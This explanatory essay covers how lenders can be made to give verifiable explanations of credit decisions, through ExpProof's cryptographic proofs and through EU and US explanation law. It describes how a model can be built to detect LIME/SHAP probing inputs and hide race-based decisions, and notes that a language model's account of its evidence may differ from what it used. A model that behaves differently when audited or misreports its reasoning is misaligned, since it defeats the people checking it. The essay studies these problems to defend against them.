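Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has a motive to give misleading explanations, because a rejected applicant could use an accurate one to prove discrimination in court. They say the bank can explain a different model from the one that made the decision, choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless, or train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

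In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to fool LIME and SHAP. Both programs test a model on artificially altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. They built a model that classified real people by race but detected the unrealistic inputs and classified those by a harmless feature. Sufficient reasons over the whole feature space would withstand this attack. If changing only a person's race reverses the decision, every sufficient reason for that decision includes race, whatever the model does with unrealistic inputs.

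In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that the owner of an unfair model can also use a surrogate to mislead, by searching for simple rules that imitate the model closely but look fair. They called this "fairwashing".

Customers can rarely detect such tricks on their own. Yadav and colleagues note that checking explanations for consistency requires many decisions and their explanations, but a customer usually has only one of each. A LIME explanation also describes only a small neighborhood of inputs, which may not contain any other customer.

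### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Companies often keep their models confidential, which makes it easier to swap one model for another. ExpProof uses two cryptographic tools to prevent this. The first is a commitment, a string that the company computes from its model's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later find other weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

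1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights. The network's architecture is public, and the settings of the explanation program are either public or part of the commitment.
2. A customer sends their data and a random number. The bank adds this number to a secret one that it has already committed to, and uses the sum to generate LIME's samples. This stops the bank from choosing samples that suit it.
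3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on samples near the customer's data. Repeating the fitting procedure inside the proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that its solution is very close to the best one.

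Yadav and colleagues tested this on networks with two layers of 16 neurons, which have fewer than a thousand weights by a rough count. The three datasets, about credit and income, had between 14 and 23 features. With 300 samples per explanation, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes.

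The cryptographic software works only with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues converted the weights to a fixed-point format with four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. The conversion helps auditing if the bank also makes its decisions with the converted network, because the proof and the deployed model then use the same arithmetic and the order of additions no longer affects the result.

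A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but the features LIME ranks highest may not guarantee the decision. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a bank from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

The same tools could in principle prove logical explanations. To show that a change would reverse a decision, the bank would have to prove only the committed network's outputs for the original and altered inputs, whereas ExpProof has to prove the outputs for 300 samples. To prove that a reason is sufficient, the bank could run a proof checker inside the zero-knowledge proof. This might work for a small credit model, but for larger networks the proof to be checked may be far too long.

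Cryptography does not prevent selective disclosure, because the second lender could produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that low income guaranteed the refusal. One remedy is to let the auditor choose the order in which the deletion algorithm tests features. If the algorithm tests *income* first and *postcode* last, it drops *income* and returns {*postcode*}. With more features, testing the suspicious feature last doesn't always keep it in the explanation, even when it is relevant.

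### The right to an explanation in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. The court handling the case found clear signs that this information was wrong, since it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

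An expert appointed by that court recommended disclosing the formula, the value of each factor for this customer, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check the formula and values. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead required a short, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to this explanation when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is fully automated.

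The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, so a contrastive explanation with concrete values has a good chance of meeting the requirement. A sufficient reason has to be short enough to understand, which rules out a list of 300 pixels. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, and either kind of explanation can leave some out. For example, the second lender's letter about income does not mention the postcode. A lender would do well to add a list of all the data used.

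The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" favors explanations that are provably true of the model over surrogates that usually agree with it. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not give the customer a separate right to the material she would need to check an explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude all such information from disclosure as a general rule. The authority or court is therefore the outside party best placed to run a verifier on a secret model.

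The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

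A sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation can explain the main elements of the model's output, but not how a loan officer used it. If the officer can overrule the model, a sufficient reason guarantees only the model's recommendation, not the refusal of the loan. The lender would have to explain the officer's part in the decision separately.

It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The amended law also exempts systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly, apart from special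 rules for public authorities. Read literally, this would exempt many existing credit models from Article 86 as well.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But an article from the Dutch research program AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give people a right to explanation, so it matters most for decisions that are not fully automated.

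### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender's statement of reasons must include the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

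The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would have led to approval. The commentary allows various ways of choosing the principal reasons, none of which requires a logical proof. For example, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants.

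A short sufficient reason could therefore go into a notice, but it might not include every principal reason. If the second lender's notice mentioned only low income, the applicant could object that her postcode was also enough for the refusal. The contrastive explanation would name both income and postcode. Length may also be a problem, since sufficient reasons for the German credit data averaged nine features.

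Whether the lender may legally use the postcode is a separate question, but the applicant can at least raise it if the notice mentions the postcode.

### From research to regular use

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a way to explain decisions made using both fixed rules and a language model. Its main example is a drug manufacturer that discovers a contaminated raw material. Staff must classify the problem, find its cause and agree on corrective action, and the person who investigates is not allowed to approve the action.

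In the proposed system, a formal model of the process determines which steps are allowed next. A language model carries out tasks within those steps, such as classifying a problem as minor, major or critical. If the language model classifies the problem as critical, the software checks that the required notice to the regulator follows, but it can't prove that the classification was correct.

An auditor would want to know why a step took place when it did, what evidence the language model used, and whether the decision met the formal constraints. The auditor can reliably establish the reason for the step's timing and whether the constraints were met from the process record and the software's checks. But the language model's account of its evidence may not match what it actually used. Rombach and colleagues therefore want every explanation to mark which parts the system guarantees and which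 are only a best effort. The neurosymbolic lender could mark its loan rule as guaranteed and its reading of the payslips as a best effort.

This is a research agenda, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the approach works in practice. They argue that the research is urgent because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed that date.

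There is little evidence about how companies use explanations in general. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, start from the premise that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". In their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, however, 15 reported that explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 11 reported moderate help. But everyone surveyed had direct experience with explanation methods, so the group probably leaves out many people who never found a use for them.

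Few of the 34 had auditing as a purpose. Three named compliance with regulations as a goal, compared with 20 who wanted to increase trust. Eight either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 11% as including a user study. Its answers matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 25. Among the people surveyed, 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Logical explanations are meant to solve that problem, but only 10 respondents had chosen their method for the rigorous research behind it, while 18 had chosen one because it was easy to implement or well documented.
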